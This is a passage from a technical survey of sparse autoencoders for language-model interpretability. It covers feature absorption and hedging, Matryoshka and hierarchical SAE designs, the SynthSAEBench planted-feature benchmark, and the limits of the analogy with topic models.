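Different random starting points also produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

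The other 70% may still represent real features. If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, each run could find a different subset. Training could also stop at different solutions, or several dictionaries could fit the data equally well. The runs used the same data, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. Any of the three would make a hierarchy harder to reproduce, because a link between two latents can recur only if both latents do.

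Very frequent latents also cause a problem like that of a root topic full of function words. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined a latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no recognizable meaning. Many specific latents were active only when it was, so it passed the usual test for being their parent. By chance, only about a fifth of an unrelated latent's activations would fall on those tokens. The overlap must have another source, perhaps the SAE's design, which allows some latents to fire only with an assigned parent.

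An SAE's fixed offset can play a similar role. In the hedging experiments with a single latent and two independent features, the offset took up the feature that had no latent. Chanin and colleagues describe the offset as a feature that is always on, which makes it a parent of every other feature.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Since the sparsity penalty favours absorption, several groups have changed the training objective or the network so that parents remain active. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and train nested dictionaries together. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the input as well as they can alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

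$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (Training may add a sparsity penalty or limit the number of active latents.)

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child. On the input $p + c$, the dictionary's squared error is 2 if the parent latent is inactive and 1 if that latent is active with weight 1. Absorption therefore raises the small dictionary's error by 1, which usually outweighs the reduction in loss it brings in the large dictionary.

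The test used a planted tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. A standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE kept parents active with their children and recovered the feature directions almost exactly. The Matryoshka SAE had the right number of latents, and its sparsity was adjusted to the true average, which an analyst of a language model does not know. The method also returns an order of latents but no links between them, so the experiment tested whether it could recover the tree's features, but not how they are connected.

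Every active feature in this test had the same strength, so the activations alone were consistent with both nested and mutually exclusive features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the correct parent and child because its objective favors a shared parent. It would incorrectly return the same pair if identical data came from mutually exclusive features with overlapping directions.

On Gemma 2, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

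| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell sharply and reconstruction worsened slightly, though the result covers only one family of parent features. Training took about 50% longer.

However, the smallest dictionary is a narrow SAE, so hedging returns. In a toy example with one parent and three children, Chanin and colleagues found that hedging added some of each child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracted some. Giving the inner dictionary a weight of 0.25 in the objective made the two effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2, setting each dictionary's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several scores, but Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight cannot always balance the two effects for every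 feature.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested objective keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same latents recur in another training run.

### SAEs with explicit parents

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the links between parent and child features into the network. Each latent of an ordinary SAE gets a small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents. The small SAE runs only if its parent is active, and at most one of its children can fire. The model represents a corgi as the general direction for dogs plus an offset that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The parent holds what its children have in common, just as a parent in a topic tree can hold the vocabulary its children share.

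On Gemma 2, this hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE and showed less absorption. It also used more similar latents for translations of the same sentence. For English and French, the eight strongest latents in each language differed by 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. Some of the improvement in reconstruction could come from having more active latents, because each of the 32 active parents can add a child.

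The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. In one, a parent latent for marriage has child latents for divorce and engagement. In another, "Bay Area" is the parent of "Stanford", which is a place within the region, not a kind of region. The design gives every parent the same number of children and only one level below it, so neither number is a finding about the language model. The true tree in Gemma 2 is unknown, so these experiments cannot show whether the method recovers it.

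Tree SAE allows more levels and changes the links between parents and children during training. A child can fire only if its assigned parent does, and each level, combined with the levels above it, must reconstruct the input. If a child stays inactive for 10 million tokens, the algorithm can move it to another parent. Parents with a large accumulated error get more children, so the number of children depends on how often a parent fires and how poorly it reconstructs its inputs, neither of which is direct evidence of real subtypes.

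Cao and colleagues show that firing together is too weak a test of a parent-child link between latents. One latent in their SAE responds to times such as "today" and "morning", but one of its supposed children responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the parent is only weakly active. A gate can force a parent to be active but cannot ensure that its activation is meaningfully strong, so partial absorption remains possible.

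They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires. The parent's and child's directions must both be among the five closest to the probe's. On GPT-2, Tree SAE produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs, and matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption.

This second condition filters out some meaningless links, but the gate enforces the first condition, and the training objective provably promotes the second. The probe also learns from the SAE's own latents, so the test has no independent evidence of what the child should be. Some links in the finished tree still fail the test. As with the hierarchical SAE, a test on a language model cannot establish that the method has recovered a true tree.

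### Planted features on a larger scale

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations that resemble those of a language model more closely than earlier toy examples did. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them are arranged in 128 trees, where each parent has four children that never fire together. On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

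Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best. When each latent was used as a detector of its closest true feature, the average F1 score was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Every feature in this benchmark is a direction, so the SAEs' errors cannot come from features that have some other form.

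The benchmark also makes pure child inputs impossible. It scales each child's strength with its parent's, so the ratio between them usually stays near 1. By the cone argument, a standard SAE should then have difficulty finding the child's direction. The small dictionaries also cause hedging, so the overall score does not show how much of the error comes from each problem.

How well Matching Pursuit SAEs recover nested features depends on the test. These SAEs select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced them with a small synthetic hierarchy, and according to Cao and colleagues, the SAEs learned its structure faithfully. In the larger benchmark, they had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction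 improved further while the match got worse. The method was evidently using accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same planted features to test whether common SAE scores track the SAEs' true quality. The measures in both papers compare latents with individual features. Neither paper scores the links between parent and child features, although the planted trees would make such a score easy to compute.

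### Where the precedent fails

An anchor word for sports has zero probability in the soccer topic, which rules out changing the soccer topic by adding or subtracting some of the sports topic. Subtracting would give the word a negative probability, which a topic can't have, and adding would give it a positive probability in soccer, so it would no longer be an anchor for sports.

A direction in a model's activations has no similar limit. The input $p + c$ can also be written as $2p + (c - p)$, so a child latent along $c - p$ fits it perfectly with nonnegative weights, as does one along $c - 10p$. The sparsity penalty rules these out, but it also rules out the true direction in favour of the absorbed one.

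Language models also seem to have more features than dimensions, so the cone of all inputs may have no edges. In a plane, for example, nonnegative combinations of three directions 120° apart reach every point. One has to group the inputs by which features are active and examine each group's cone separately, much as the theorem on topic trees separates documents by path. A topic tree might have a few dozen paths, but there are more than $10^{100}$ ways to choose 34 features from 16,384. Even among the combinations that a tree allows, most would never occur in any collection of text.

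A 300-word document provides 300 draws from the same topic proportions, so an algorithm can count pairs of words to average out the noise and obtain $Q = ARA^\top$. A token provides only one activation vector at a given layer, so there is no equivalent of a longer document. Averaging the products of activation coordinates over many tokens gives a matrix of the same form, $D\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]D^\top$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $a$ holds their weights. But without nonnegative directions and anchor coordinates, many dictionaries produce the same matrix. Researchers can, however, record an activation almost exactly, while the word frequencies in a short document are very noisy.

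Researchers can also change a language model's activations and observe the effect, but they can't do anything equivalent with a fixed collection of articles. Such interventions could help when the activations alone are consistent with both nested and mutually exclusive features. In the "short" example, the ablations showed that the model used the part of the latent that pointed along "starts with S". A further experiment could remove only that part and test whether the model's output still reflects the word's meaning. If it did, the parent and child would be separate in the model's computation, even though they always appear together.

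Such experiments require a candidate parent and a behaviour that depends on it. Chanin and colleagues had both because the first letter of a token is known and the model can be asked for it. Their test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2, because by later layers the model has moved the letter's information to another token. Nobody has yet identified a suitable behaviour for most of the thousands of latents in a dictionary.
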